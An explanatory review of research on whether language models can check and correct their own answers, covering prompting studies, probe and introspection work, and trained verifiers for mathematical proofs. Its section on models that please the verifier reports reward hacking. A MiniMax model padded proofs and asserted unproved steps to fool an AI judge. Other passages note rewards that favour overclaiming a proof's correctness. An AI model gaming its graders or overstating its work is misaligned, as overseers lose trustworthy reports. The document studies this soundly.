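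## Experiments that ask a model to recheck its own answer

In the simplest test of whether a model can check itself, a researcher gives it a problem, tells it to look for mistakes in its answer, and then asks for a final answer. If the final answers are right more often than the first ones, the check helped. Several papers in 2023 reported large gains from this procedure.

### Reviewing answers to school mathematics

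Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, suspected that much of the reported gain came from outside the model. They studied intrinsic self-correction, in which a model revises its answer without outside feedback. They tested models including GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, on tasks including GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems.

GPT-4 got 95.5% of a sample of 200 problems right at the first attempt. Its score fell to 91.5% after one round of review and 89.0% after two. The older GPT-3.5 had a much larger drop on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three quarters of the time. When it switched, it more often changed a right answer to a wrong one than corrected a wrong one.

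Some of the earlier experiments had used the answer key to decide when to stop revising. When Huang and colleagues did the same, GPT-4's score rose to 97.5%. But this procedure cannot lower a score, because it never changes a right answer. On a multiple-choice test, it also helps the model by ruling out wrong options. GPT-3.5 rose from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonSenseQA, which has five options per question. Replacing each wrong answer with a random pick from the other four options, with a second pick if the first was wrong, would have raised the score to about 88%, so nearly all of GPT-3.5's gain could have come from the key.

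GPT-4's high first score also left little room for improvement. It got 191 answers right and only nine wrong, so a review that corrected all nine would still have lowered the score if it changed ten right answers to wrong ones.

Huang and colleagues also tested debate, in which copies of a model read and criticise each other's answers. Three copies of GPT-3.5 debated for two rounds, which took nine responses per problem, and scored 83.0%. Asking the same model nine times independently and taking the most common answer scored 88.2%. Both methods beat a single answer, which scored 76.7%, but the debate seems to have worked mainly as an inefficient form of voting.

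Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, blamed the instructions for the drop in accuracy when models recheck their answers. Telling a model to "find problems" with its answer suggests that there are some. They used neutral wording and set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero. GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 94.5% to 89.5% with the "find problems" instruction and rose to 95% with the neutral one.

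This explains the fall well, but it is little evidence that reviewing helps. GPT-4 gained about half a percentage point on average across six benchmarks. Huang and colleagues had seen a similarly small change when they tried several wordings on GPT-4 Turbo, which lost only half a point on GSM8K when simply asked to verify its answer. These models seem to have mostly kept their answers when the instruction was fair.

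Liu and colleagues found some bigger gains. The 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, an open model from Alibaba, went from 74.5% to 88.6% on GSM8K. However, the 3-billion-parameter version scored 85.2% on its first attempt, so the larger model's first answers were probably well below what it could do. Huang and colleagues found the same problem in an earlier experiment on writing under set constraints. With the experiment's original prompts, self-correction raised the score from 53.0% to 61.1%. When they put the full requirements into the first prompt, the model scored 81.8% on its first attempt, and self-correction then lowered the score to 75.1%.

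In *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed this literature and concluded that any fair test has to start from the best first answer the model can give. By that standard, they found no convincing case of a model improving its answers through prompting alone, except on tasks well suited to self-correction, such as those where the answer splits into parts that are easy to check separately. The main difficulty was finding the errors. Self-correction did work when reliable feedback came from outside, for example from running code, and when developers had trained a model for it on a large scale.

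### Puzzles with an exact checker

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, thought that tests like GSM8K were too easy and that models might have memorised parts of them. They gave GPT-4 100 puzzles of each of four kinds, all of which a short program can check exactly:

- In Game of 24, the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24.
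- Graph colouring is the map problem again, with linked points in a small network instead of neighbouring regions.
- Blocksworld is the block-stacking puzzle that the Apple team later used too.
- Mystery Blocksworld is the same puzzle with misleading names, so that an action might be called "succumb".

GPT-4 proposed a solution and judged it in a separate query. If it rejected the solution, its criticism went into the next prompt along with the history of earlier attempts, for up to 15 rounds. In other runs, a sound verifier judged the solutions instead, and its feedback either indicated only that the answer was wrong or also identified the first error. In the last variant, the sound verifier still checked each solution, but GPT-4 received no feedback. It got the original question again, up to 15 times, until a solution passed.

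| Puzzles solved (%) | One answer | GPT-4 judges itself | Sound verifier, "wrong" only | Sound verifier, first error named | Up to 15 fresh guesses, sound verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 36 | 38 | 28 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 38 | 37 | 40 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 60 | 87 | 68 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 9 |

The verifier's errors explain the fall in graph colouring accuracy from 16% to 2%. In a separate test of its verdicts, GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings, a false negative rate of 95.8%. At that rate, it would reject about 15 of the 16 correct answers it gave at its first attempt. GPT-4 then produces another colouring, which is usually wrong.

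GPT-4's few approvals were not evidence that a colouring was right. It accepted 4.2% of the right colourings and 6.5% of the wrong ones. At these rates, it would approve about 0.7 right colourings and 5.5 wrong ones out of 100 first attempts, so only 11% of the approved colourings would be right, compared with 16% before any checking. GPT-4's verdicts were correct 72.4% of the time, while a checker that rejected everything would have been correct 76.4% of the time.

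GPT-4's verdicts were much better in Game of 24, where it rejected 20.7% of the right answers and accepted 10.4% of the wrong ones. But because it solved only 5% of the puzzles at the first attempt, at those rates it would still accept about ten wrong answers for every four right ones. Its verdicts also sometimes contradicted its own arithmetic. Given expressions that equal 24, it calculated the value correctly for 81.6% of them but labelled only 79.1% as correct.

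Blocksworld was the exception. GPT-4 solved more of these puzzles to begin with and rejected only 15.5% of the right plans, so checking its own answers helped. (The paper gives an accuracy of 71.8% for Blocksworld, but its error counts imply 82.4%.) Mystery Blocksworld has the same logic with different names, and there GPT-4 rejected 97.1% of the right plans. This is good evidence for the sceptics, because GPT-4's ability to check a plan seemed to depend on the familiar names.

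A sound verifier helped on all four kinds of puzzle. Stechly and colleagues concluded that the content of the criticism hardly mattered, because up to 15 fresh guesses did about as well as detailed feedback. This holds for graph colouring and Mystery Blocksworld, and roughly for Game of 24, where 25 guesses reached 42%, but it is wrong for Blocksworld. Feedback was useful where GPT-4 could understand it, and in Blocksworld naming the first error raised the score from 60% to 87%, while even 25 guesses reached only 72%.

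Repeated guessing is also limited, because a verifier can only pick from the answers the model produces. If every colouring puzzle had been equally hard, 15 independent guesses, each with a 16% chance of being right, would have solved 93% of them. The actual figure was 40%, so there must have been many puzzles that GPT-4 almost never got right.

### The LLM-Modulo design

In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) turned these findings into a design for planning systems. A language model proposes a plan, and critics examine it. Hard critics check correctness, such as whether each action is possible or whether a trip stays within budget. Soft critics judge style and may themselves be language models. A controller collects the objections and sends them back to the model, and the loop repeats until every hard critic approves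 the plan.

People have only two roles. An expert approves the description of the world that the critics rely on, once for each kind of task, and the user says what the plan should achieve. Kambhampati and colleagues keep people out of the loop itself, partly to save their time and partly because someone who keeps re-prompting a model can steer it to the answer without realising. The horse Clever Hans appeared to do sums in a similar way, by reading its questioner's reactions.

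With this set-up, the success rate reached 82% in Blocksworld within 15 rounds and 70% in a logistics task. It stayed at about 10% in Mystery Blocksworld because the model rarely proposed a plan worth checking. On a travel-planning benchmark where the best earlier methods had reached 0.7% with GPT-3.5 Turbo, the group reported about six times the baseline performance.

The advantage of this design is that any plan that passes is correct, whatever produced it, as long as the critics' description of the world is accurate and complete. If the description leaves out a closed road, the system will approve a plan to drive down it. Although language models don't give the final verdict on a plan, Kambhampati and colleagues let them help build the checker by drafting these descriptions and writing some of the critics' code, with people signing off the result.

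Models are bad at checking a colouring, even though checking one is much easier than finding one. The group argues that this is because a model does something closer to approximate retrieval than to reasoning, so the difficulty of the task for an ordinary algorithm has no bearing on how well the model does it. They also argue that a system which spends constant time on each token cannot reason in a principled way, but this argument, like the Sikkas' operation count, does not account for what a model can do by writing more tokens. The retrieval argument fits the Mystery Blocksworld results well. It allows for exceptions, and the group acknowledges that training on corrections might produce a model that can verify plans, although without a guarantee.

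### Retests on later models

The models in these experiments date from 2023 and 2024, and none was a reasoning model. A prompting experiment tests how one model responds to one instruction, so a model's failure cannot establish a limit on later models. Huang and colleagues qualified their claim with the word "Yet" in their title. Reasoning models now often recheck their work without being told to.

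Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, tested self-correction by planting errors. A model wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution. A second model then altered that text, for example by changing 1.5 to 15 or a multiplication to a division. The first model continued from the altered text as if it had written all of it, without being told to look for mistakes.

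In one problem, Eliza earns $10 an hour and 1.2 times that for overtime. The altered text gave the overtime rate as 1.5 times, or $15. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, continued the text by pointing out that the multiplier in the problem was 1.2, then corrected the rate to $12 and continued from there.

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, scored 96.4% on GSM8K normally and 89.3% with planted errors. QwQ, a smaller reasoning model, scored 66.4% with planted errors. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, which are not reasoning models, both scored a little over 40%, and the three smallest models scored around 10%. When another model had written the opening, R1's score hardly changed but QwQ's dropped to 24.0%, so QwQ's checking seems to depend on seeing its own style of writing.

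R1's result is hard to reconcile with the idea that language models cannot correct themselves without outside help, but it is weaker evidence that they can correct ordinary mistakes. Silver and colleagues warn that planted errors may be unusually easy to correct. A changed digit contradicts the text around it, while a model that has misread a problem still misreads it when it rechecks its answer. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (Wu, Kapur and colleagues, 2025) reports that training models to correct inserted errors brought no significant improvement even on simple tasks, in part because the models' own errors were of a different kind.

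A correct final answer does not prove that the model corrected a planted error, because the model may have ignored the altered text. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) distinguishes between experiments in which the model visibly corrects the error, silently bypasses it and still answers correctly, or carries it through to a wrong answer. Visible correction occurred in 27% of the continuations.

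*Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests a different skill, acting on feedback, and includes the strongest recent models. In it, 19 models wrote short texts under rules that a program could check. Some texts needed an exact number of words, some needed particular words in particular places, and some combined a set number of sentences with other limits, such as forbidden words. Each type had 480 cases. After each draft, the program listed every remaining fault, and the model had up to eight revisions to fix them.

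OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 99.8% of cases and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in 99.0%. The tiny Qwen3 1.7B had the lowest success rate, at 17.4%. Between these extremes, size was a poor predictor of success. Llama 3.1 8B reached 75.8%, while Qwen3 32B, with four times as many parameters, reached 56.0%. Llama also beat three other small and medium-sized models by between 42 and 77 percentage points when they all revised the same drafts, so better first drafts do not explain its success.

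Models that failed tended to repeat themselves. On the word-count task, 84.8% of failed runs contained a draft identical to an earlier one. Jiang and colleagues tried deleting the earlier conversation when a run got stuck, leaving only the current draft and its faults. Llama 3.1 8B was then 42 percentage points more likely to write something new at the next step, but its final success rate in these cases rose by only 11 points, to 21.7%.

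Acting on a correct list of faults is nearly a solved problem for the best models of 2026, at least in short texts where the program reports exactly how many words to cut. In 2024, GPT-4 made little use of detailed feedback on three of the four puzzles, though those puzzles were harder. But the program did all the checking here. None of these retests asked a leading model of late 2026 to judge its own answers to hard problems unaided, so they do not update the 95.8% figure.

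### Errors that a model registers but does not report

All these experiments judge a model by what it writes, but a model might compute that something is wrong without writing so. As a model processes each token, every layer of its network produces a list of numbers called a hidden state. Researchers can train a probe, a small separate classifier, to predict from these numbers whether the model's current answer is right.

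In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied six open reasoning models. Such models often reach an answer, write "wait" or "alternatively", and try again. The researchers split the models' reasoning at these words and used another model to mark each intermediate answer right or wrong. They then trained a probe to predict those labels from the hidden state at the end of each piece.

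One way to score a probe is to measure how often it rates a right answer above a wrong one. Guessing would score 50%. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the probes scored 80% to 84% on three sets of mathematics problems and 67% on logic puzzles. For a 32-billion-parameter model, they scored over 90% on competition mathematics. The signal was much weaker in a similar model that wasn't trained in long reasoning.

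The models evidently did not make full use of this information, because they kept reasoning after reaching answers that their hidden states marked as right. When Zhang and colleagues stopped the reasoning as soon as the probe predicted with high confidence that an answer was correct, the models used up to 24% fewer tokens with no loss of accuracy.

It is less clear what the probe detects. A probe trained on GSM8K scored only 56% on the logic puzzles, hardly better than guessing, so it had not found a general signal for correctness. Probes were also about 65% accurate just a tenth of the way through a piece of reasoning, long before the model reached its answer, compared with 79% at their peak. This would be expected if the probe were partly measuring how hard the problem is.

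A probe may also detect a verdict that has no effect on what the model does. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) asked twelve models to judge a proposed answer and, in a separate trial, to solve the problem after seeing the same proposal presented as outside evidence. On logic problems, the models adopted 93% to 100% of the wrong proposals that they had correctly rejected when asked to judge them. In one Llama model, they could find the verdict in the hidden states, but shifting those states towards the opposite verdict barely changed the final answer. The same intervention did change a Gemma model's answers. The gap between judging and answering looks like a larger version of GPT-4's trouble with Game of 24, where it could do the arithmetic correctly and still give the wrong verdict.

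Stronger evidence comes from disabling parts of a network. In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) used the method behind DeepSeek-R1 to train a model on CountDown, a number puzzle much like Game of 24. They then looked for the parts it used to check its attempts. They could stop it verifying its answers by disabling as few as three attention heads, components that carry information forward from earlier tokens. So at least in this model, which was trained on a single puzzle, checking was a real step in the computation, and the words "success" and "incorrect" reflected that step.

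Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, combined planted errors with measurements of this kind. They inserted a false sum, such as 3 + 4 = 6, into the working of four open reasoning models and let the models continue. In one case the error spread through the working and led to an answer of $20. The model then ended its working and gave the correct answer, $18, without mentioning any mistake.

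The three models derived from DeepSeek-R1 gave a right answer after wrong working in 55% to 78% of the GSM8K problems, and openly corrected the error in fewer than 6%. The fourth model, Qwen3-4B, openly corrected 42.7% of the errors in its working. Phan and colleagues considered whether the models had memorised the answers, or had solved the problem again without using the working. The effect persisted on newly written problems, and also when the researchers hid the question so that the model had only the faulty working.

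They then averaged the hidden states from the runs with silent recovery and subtracted the average for normal runs. The difference, which they call the critique vector, is a direction in the space of hidden states. The words most closely associated with it include "Wait" and "Nope". Adding the vector to Qwen3-4B's hidden states raised its accuracy on problems with planted errors from 77% to nearly 90%, and subtracting it lowered accuracy to just over 50%. Adding it also made the models about five points better at finding the faulty step in written solutions to Olympiad-level problems.

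However, the models rarely recovered silently from their own mistakes. The 8-billion-parameter model reached a wrong conclusion in its working on 17.5% of ordinary GSM8K problems, and its final answer was right in only about one in nine of these cases. The other models did even worse. Adding the critique vector modestly improved results on ordinary benchmarks, though one model got slightly worse on GSM8K. The models clearly have some mechanism for catching errors, but it responds far more readily to an obviously false sum than to a plausible mistake of their own.

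Anthropic's experiments on introspection test more directly whether a model can report on its internal state. Because a model may invent descriptions of its own thoughts, Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, created a known internal state to compare them with. He recorded the pattern of activity associated with a concept, added that pattern to the network while the model was doing something else, and asked whether the model noticed anything unusual. Sometimes it said that it did and named the right concept.

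*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a detection rate of about 20% for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, with almost no false alarms. The models' reports are therefore nearly always justified, but they miss about four cases out of five. Models could often tell that something had happened but made up what it was. The paper also cites Rivera and Africa, who used light additional training to raise detection to as much as 95.5%, again without false alarms, on concepts that were not in the training set. This suggests that the low rate in ordinary models is mostly due to what developers have trained them to report.

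The results depend on the prompt. *Latent Introspection* (2026) examines both a model's replies and the probabilities it gives to possible replies. In that study, a large Llama model identified injections with 75.2% accuracy, but its accuracy fell to 37.9% when the prompt included a document about introspection. The same kind of document helped a Qwen model.

Detecting an injected concept is only indirect evidence that a model could detect a false step, because an injected concept is not a mistake in reasoning. But Lindsey also found that models have some ability to distinguish their earlier internal states from text they have read, and he used the method to study whether they can detect words that someone else put into their replies. If they can, this may help explain why they catch planted errors so much more easily than their own. They may be reacting to a sentence they would not have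 written, whether or not it is false.

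## Experiments that train a model to check its own work

Developers can reward a model for checking its work well, instead of relying on an instruction to bring out the skill. To do this, they need a way to tell good checks from bad ones. An answer key is enough for problems with a single right answer, and the first clear success used one.

### Two attempts at each problem

Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash got worse when it rechecked its answers. On MATH, a set of competition problems, it scored 52.6% on the first attempt and 41.4% after a prompt saying there might be an error in its solution. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) first trained the model to imitate examples of successful corrections. It learned either to correct the mistakes in the examples but not its own, which were different, or to leave its answers unchanged.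 Ordinary reinforcement learning also taught it to leave its answers unchanged. A model can earn the full reward by getting the first answer right and repeating it, so it doesn't need to learn to correct itself.

The SCoRe method has two stages. In stage one, only the second answer earns a reward, and a penalty keeps the first answers close to what the original model would have written. The model therefore sees many of its own typical mistakes and is rewarded for fixing them. In stage two, each answer earns 1 if right and 0 if wrong, and the second answer also earns a bonus of α × (second score − first score). With α = 10, for example, the bonus adds 10 to the reward for correcting a wrong answer and subtracts 10 for changing a right answer to a wrong one.

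After this training, the model scored 60.0% at the first attempt and 64.4% at the second. On the 500 test problems, the second attempt corrected 29 wrong answers and spoiled 7 right ones, while the original model had corrected 23 and spoiled 79. So in mathematics the training mainly taught the model to stop spoiling right answers. In programming it did more to improve the model's ability to correct wrong ones, and Gemini 1.0 Pro went from 52.4% at the first attempt to 64.6% at the second.

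In one example, the model had to find the remainder when (n + 2)(n + 4)(n + 6) is divided by 7, given that n leaves a remainder of 2. It correctly reduced this to 4 × 6 × 8 = 192 but gave the remainder as 1. On its second attempt, it replaced the 8 with 1, which leaves the same remainder when divided by 7. This reduced the product to 24, and the model gave the correct remainder, 3.

Kumar and colleagues report a gain of 15.6 percentage points on MATH, because reviewing its answers lowered the model's accuracy by 11.2 points before SCoRe training and raised it by 4.4 points afterward. A more useful comparison is with ordinary reinforcement learning on single answers, which reached 61.8% on the first attempt. SCoRe scored only 2.6 points higher and needed two attempts. Revising answers still helped more than generating the same number independently. With a majority vote over 32 answers per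 problem, accuracy rose by 7.4 points when all 32 were independent and by 10.5 points when 16 were revisions of the other 16.

The model corrected itself without outside feedback during these tests, which is called intrinsic self-correction. Prompting alone had rarely achieved this. However, the reward during training came from an answer key, which is little help with proofs.

### A verifier for written proofs

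Checking only a model's final answer can reward faulty reasoning that reaches the right number, and many theorems have no numerical answer to check. The Chinese company DeepSeek therefore trained a model to judge the reasoning itself. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that when the proof-writing model, the generator, was asked to write a proof and then assess it, it initially tended to call the proof correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws. However, it could improve a proof when given the verifier's criticism.

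They trained the verifier first. They collected 17,503 problems from Art of Problem Solving, a website for competition mathematics, and had a DeepSeek model write proofs. Mathematical experts scored a sample of these on a three-level scale:

- 1 for a complete and rigorous proof
- 0.5 for a proof that is sound overall but has minor errors or omits details
- 0 for a proof with a fatal error or a serious gap.

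The verifier reads a problem and a proof without seeing a reference solution, then lists any faults and scores the proof. Its reward is 1 minus the difference between its score and the expert's. For example, it gets a reward of 0.5 if it scores a perfect proof as 0.5, and 0 if it scores a worthless proof as 1.

This reward ignores the list of faults, so a verifier could overlook the real flaw in a proof, invent another and still receive full reward. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026) includes an extreme example from an untrained verifier. The problem was to count the triples of whole numbers from 1 to 5 for which (a + b)(a + c)(b + c) is not divisible by 4. The right answer is 48, and the proposed answer was 54. The verifier gave the verdict "incorrect", but in its explanation it recalculated 54 and concluded that the answer was right after all.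 A reward based only on the verdict would still give this response full reward. *ProofVerifier* (2026) reports that such rewards can lead verifiers to repeat phrases, interrupt themselves and give verdicts with hardly any argument, while still sometimes getting the verdict right.

DeepSeek's remedy was meta-verification, which means checking whether the faults a verifier reports are real and justify its verdict. Experts scored a set of the verifier's analyses, and the team trained a meta-verifier on those scores. The team then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score, so a correct verdict with worthless reasons received no reward.

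The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on proofs held back from training, while the accuracy of the scores stayed the same. But both quality figures come from the meta-verifier, and the verifier had been trained to get high ratings from it, so some rise was likely even if the analyses had not become more truthful.

A separate experiment gives the method some support. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model to verify university-level proofs. Before training, the model rejected 51.6% of invalid proofs. Rewarding only the verdict raised this to 67.3%, and rewarding the explanation as well raised it to 72.1%. Both trained versions accepted about two thirds of the valid proofs. Most of the improvement therefore came from training on verdicts, and the test's 94 proofs were too few to be sure that rewarding explanations added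 the other five points. Kong's meta-verifier also had an easier task than DeepSeek's, because it could compare each explanation with an expert's notes on the same proof.

The method also works on images. *OmniVerifier-M1* (2026) reports that image verifiers learned more from marking where a fault was than from explaining it in words.

### Rewarding honest self-assessment

With a verifier in place, DeepSeek trained the generator. It had to write a proof and then assess it in the verifier's format. The reward was

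R = F × (0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × m)

Here F is 1 if the response has the required layout and 0 otherwise, s is the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the score the generator gives itself, and m is the meta-verifier's score for the self-assessment. If the layout is correct and m is 1, the rewards are:

| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (worthless) | 0 | 0.24 |
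| 0 (worthless) | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 (minor errors) | 0.5 | 0.38 + 0.24 = 0.62 |
| 0.5 (minor errors) | 1 | 0.38 + 0.12 = 0.50 |
| 1 (correct) | 0 | 0.76 |
| 1 (correct) | 1 | 1 |

The generator gets some reward for admitting that a proof is flawed, but a correct proof gets at least 0.76, so its best strategy is to find and fix any faults before it finishes. To help it, the prompt includes the scoring rules and a warning that the graders will detect and penalise cheating.

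The formula doesn't reward caution, though. If a proof has a 60% chance of being correct and a 40% chance of being worthless, the self-assessment earns an average of 0.144 for claiming a score of 1, 0.12 for claiming 0.5, and 0.096 for claiming 0. The generator therefore does best by calling the proof perfect.

Honesty here also means agreement with the verifier. If the verifier misses a flaw, the generator earns the full reward for missing it too.

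### Labels without experts

As the generator improved, its remaining mistakes became harder to spot. To keep improving, it needed a verifier that remained better at judging proofs than the generator was at writing them. Researchers call this difference the generation-verification gap. The verifier needed labels for the new proofs, and experts were slow to provide them.

Shao and colleagues automated the labelling. The verifier writes many independent analyses of a proof. Whenever an analysis reports a fault, the team runs several meta-verifications on it and accepts the analysis if most of them agree with it. If enough of the analyses that give the lowest score are accepted, the proof gets that score. If no reported fault is confirmed, the proof gets a 1. The team discards the remaining proofs or sends them to experts.

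This assumes that confirming a fault is easier than finding one, and that repeated analyses find more faults. If a single analysis has a 30% chance of detecting a certain flaw, at least one of 16 independent analyses will detect it 99.7% of the time. But if the verifier cannot detect the flaw at all, more analyses will not help, and the flawed proof will enter the training data as correct.

In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgement in quality checks, but they give no figure.

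### Contest results and their graders

By the end, one model was both writing and checking the proofs. For the hardest problems, it wrote 64 proofs and 64 analyses checking each one. It then paired each of the 64 best proofs with eight analyses and wrote a revised proof for every pair. It repeated this for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 checks.

| Test | Result | Grader |
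|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) 2025 | 5 of 6 problems | Experts |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 problems, and part of another | Experts |
| Putnam 2024, for North American undergraduates | 118 of 120 points; the best human scored 90 | Experts |
| IMO-ProofBench, 60 problems | Ahead of Google's gold-medal Deep Think system on the easier half | Experts |
| 91 in-house problems | Ahead of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five areas | Its own verifier |
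| 31 problems shortlisted for the 2024 IMO | Better proofs with more rounds of revision | Its own verifier |

The comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini is the least convincing of these results, because only DeepSeek's model was trained to get high scores from the verifier that graded all the models. The expert grades are much better evidence. However, solutions to all three contests were public before the paper appeared, so the model may have seen some of them.

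These scores also don't establish that a model needs training in self-checking to do this well. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025) reports the same five solutions from existing models that were only instructed to verify and revise their work. DeepSeek's training does seem to have made the generator report its failures more accurately. When it did not fully solve a problem, it typically identified the real faults in its proof, whereas before the training it had labelled such proofs correct. Shao and colleagues give no count of these cases.

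### Learning only to judge

DeepSeek trained its model both to write and to check, so its results do not show how much each skill depends on the other. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, trained the two skills separately. They trained one copy of each of three small Qwen models to solve mathematics problems, and rewarded another copy only for correctly judging whether its own answers were right. They used reference answers to label each answer right or wrong, and each batch contained equal numbers of both.

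They tested the copies on six sets of mathematics problems, and on judging solutions written by a different model:

| Model size (parameters) | Training | Problems solved (%) | Verdicts correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | To solve | 20.2 | 46.0 |
| 1.5 billion | To judge | 21.7 | 62.3 |
| 3 billion | To solve | 28.5 | 55.2 |
| 3 billion | To judge | 29.5 | 65.7 |
| 7 billion | To solve | 38.9 | 68.8 |
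| 7 billion | To judge | 38.4 | 69.5 |

The copies that had learned only to judge solved about as many problems as those that had practised solving them. They also wrote less. The 7-billion-parameter copy trained to judge used 1,152 tokens per problem, compared with 4,458 for the one trained to solve. Chen and colleagues think that a model which can recognise a likely mistake does less pointless rechecking. A simpler explanation may also contribute: judging an answer often requires solving the problem again, so rewarding correct verdicts indirectly rewards solving.

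The shorter answers may come with lower accuracy on harder problems. On the 2025 questions from AIME, an American competition, the 7-billion-parameter model solved 11.7% after learning to judge and 18.1% after learning to solve.

Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to solve problems does not teach a model to check answers. Their results support this for the two smaller models. The largest model, however, improved from 64.5% correct verdicts to 68.8% after learning to solve problems, nearly as much as it improved after learning to check answers. The difference between the two skills may therefore shrink as models grow, but they did not test larger models.

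Alternating between the two kinds of training worked best for the largest model, which then solved 40.3% of the problems. Mixing both objectives into every training step gave 37.2%, which was worse than training it only to solve. *OmniVerifier-M1* likewise found that separate rewards for verdicts and explanations worked better.

### Models that learn to please the verifier

A model that trains against an AI verifier can improve its score by writing better proofs or by finding out what the verifier overlooks. *MaxProof*, a paper from the Chinese company MiniMax, describes the second problem in an early attempt that used a single AI judge to score proofs. Scores went up, but the share of proofs that the judge rated at least 0.7 and an independent scorer rated at most 0.3 also rose, from 2.9% to 8.0%.

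The style of the proofs also changed. They nearly tripled in length, from about 3,500 to 10,000 characters, and most came to include numbered steps and a section headed "Verification". The share that began with "We are given" rose from 10% to 90%. At difficult points, the model often wrote that something "can be shown" without proving it.

For its next model, M3, MiniMax used leading outside models to supply the reward because it decided its own models were not yet good enough judges. The new system gives obviously abnormal outputs a zero, rewrites the rest in a uniform style so that presentation counts for less, and sends each proof to three differently configured verifiers. The reward is the lowest of the three scores. This rejects more good proofs, but MiniMax accepts that because rewarding a bad proof trains the model to fool the verifiers.

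MiniMax then used the outside verifiers' criticisms as training material. It trained one copy of its model to find errors, with a reward of 0.7 × (errors matched) + 0.3 × (verdict), so a correct guess that identified no real error could earn at most 0.3. It trained another copy to repair faulty proofs, and merged the skills of these two copies and the copy that writes proofs into M3.

To solve a contest problem, M3 typically writes 32 proofs and checks each one four times. It then picks the best four and writes two new versions of each, one with local repairs and one that takes a new direction. The search ends early only if two different proofs pass every check, because a flawed proof could pass by mistake. The final answer is the winner of a knockout tournament between the best proofs.

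*MaxProof* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that M3 used this method to score 35 out of 42 on IMO 2025 and 36 out of 42 on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad. The website Engineer's Codex lists its scores without the search as 27 and 26. If those figures are correct, checking and revising its own proofs added 8 and 10 points, more than one full problem is worth on either exam.

MiniMax's early trouble can be avoided. *QED-Nano* (2026) trained a much smaller model that matched or beat DeepSeekMath-V2 when combined with a search procedure. The researchers read a selection of its proofs to check whether it was exploiting its AI grader and found a large disagreement over the score on only one problem.

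### An officially graded contest

NVIDIA entered a system in the 2026 IMO, where the contest's own graders marked its proofs and nobody could have trained it on the solutions. The system, described in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026), used three versions of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra model and had no formal proof checker or internet access. The team trained one version with DeepSeek's reward but set the weight on self-assessment to zero.

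The system scored 30 out of 42, one point above the gold-medal threshold. Two of the three versions checked each proof eight times apiece and accepted it only if all 16 verdicts were favourable. So a generator can reach gold-medal level without being rewarded for honesty about its own proofs, provided that trained verifiers check them afterwards.

The search found proofs that passed this test for four of the six problems, and the official graders gave all four full marks. It found no such proof for the other two, and its best attempts received one point each. On this small sample, the verifiers' decisions to accept matched the graders' marks, but their average scores were less accurate and implied a total of about 32 points. A jury of three leading models from other companies gave nearly the same total because it also scored the two unsolved problems too high.

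Moshkov and colleagues then examined 300 proofs from their development problems, using the jury's grades as the standard. The 16-verdict rule had accepted 25 proofs, of which 23 deserved full marks and one had a trivial fault. The last was worthless because it depended on an invalid symmetry argument, and a counterexample disproved its conclusion. All three versions of Nemotron had still given it full marks eight times out of eight. Extra checks could not have caught this error, because every version consistently missed it. The rule also rejected 81.3% of the proofs that the jury considered correct.

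### Keeping a right answer under pressure

Learning to check its own work should also help a model judge whether someone else's objection is valid. Abbasloo and Cheng (2026) tested this at Microsoft Research in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*. They trained two open models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 9B, in several ways, including SCoRe and a method in which the model judges its answer before committing to it. Each version then received the same first answer and the same objection from an outside model, and had to decide whether the objection was valid before giving a final answer.

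When Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote the objections, the original Qwen model kept a right answer against a wrong objection 30.6% of the time, compared with 26.9% after SCoRe and 30.7% after training in self-judgement. All three versions accepted valid objections at least 97% of the time, so they gave way to most objections, valid or wrong. SCoRe slightly improved the model's first answers but did not teach it to tell valid objections from wrong ones.

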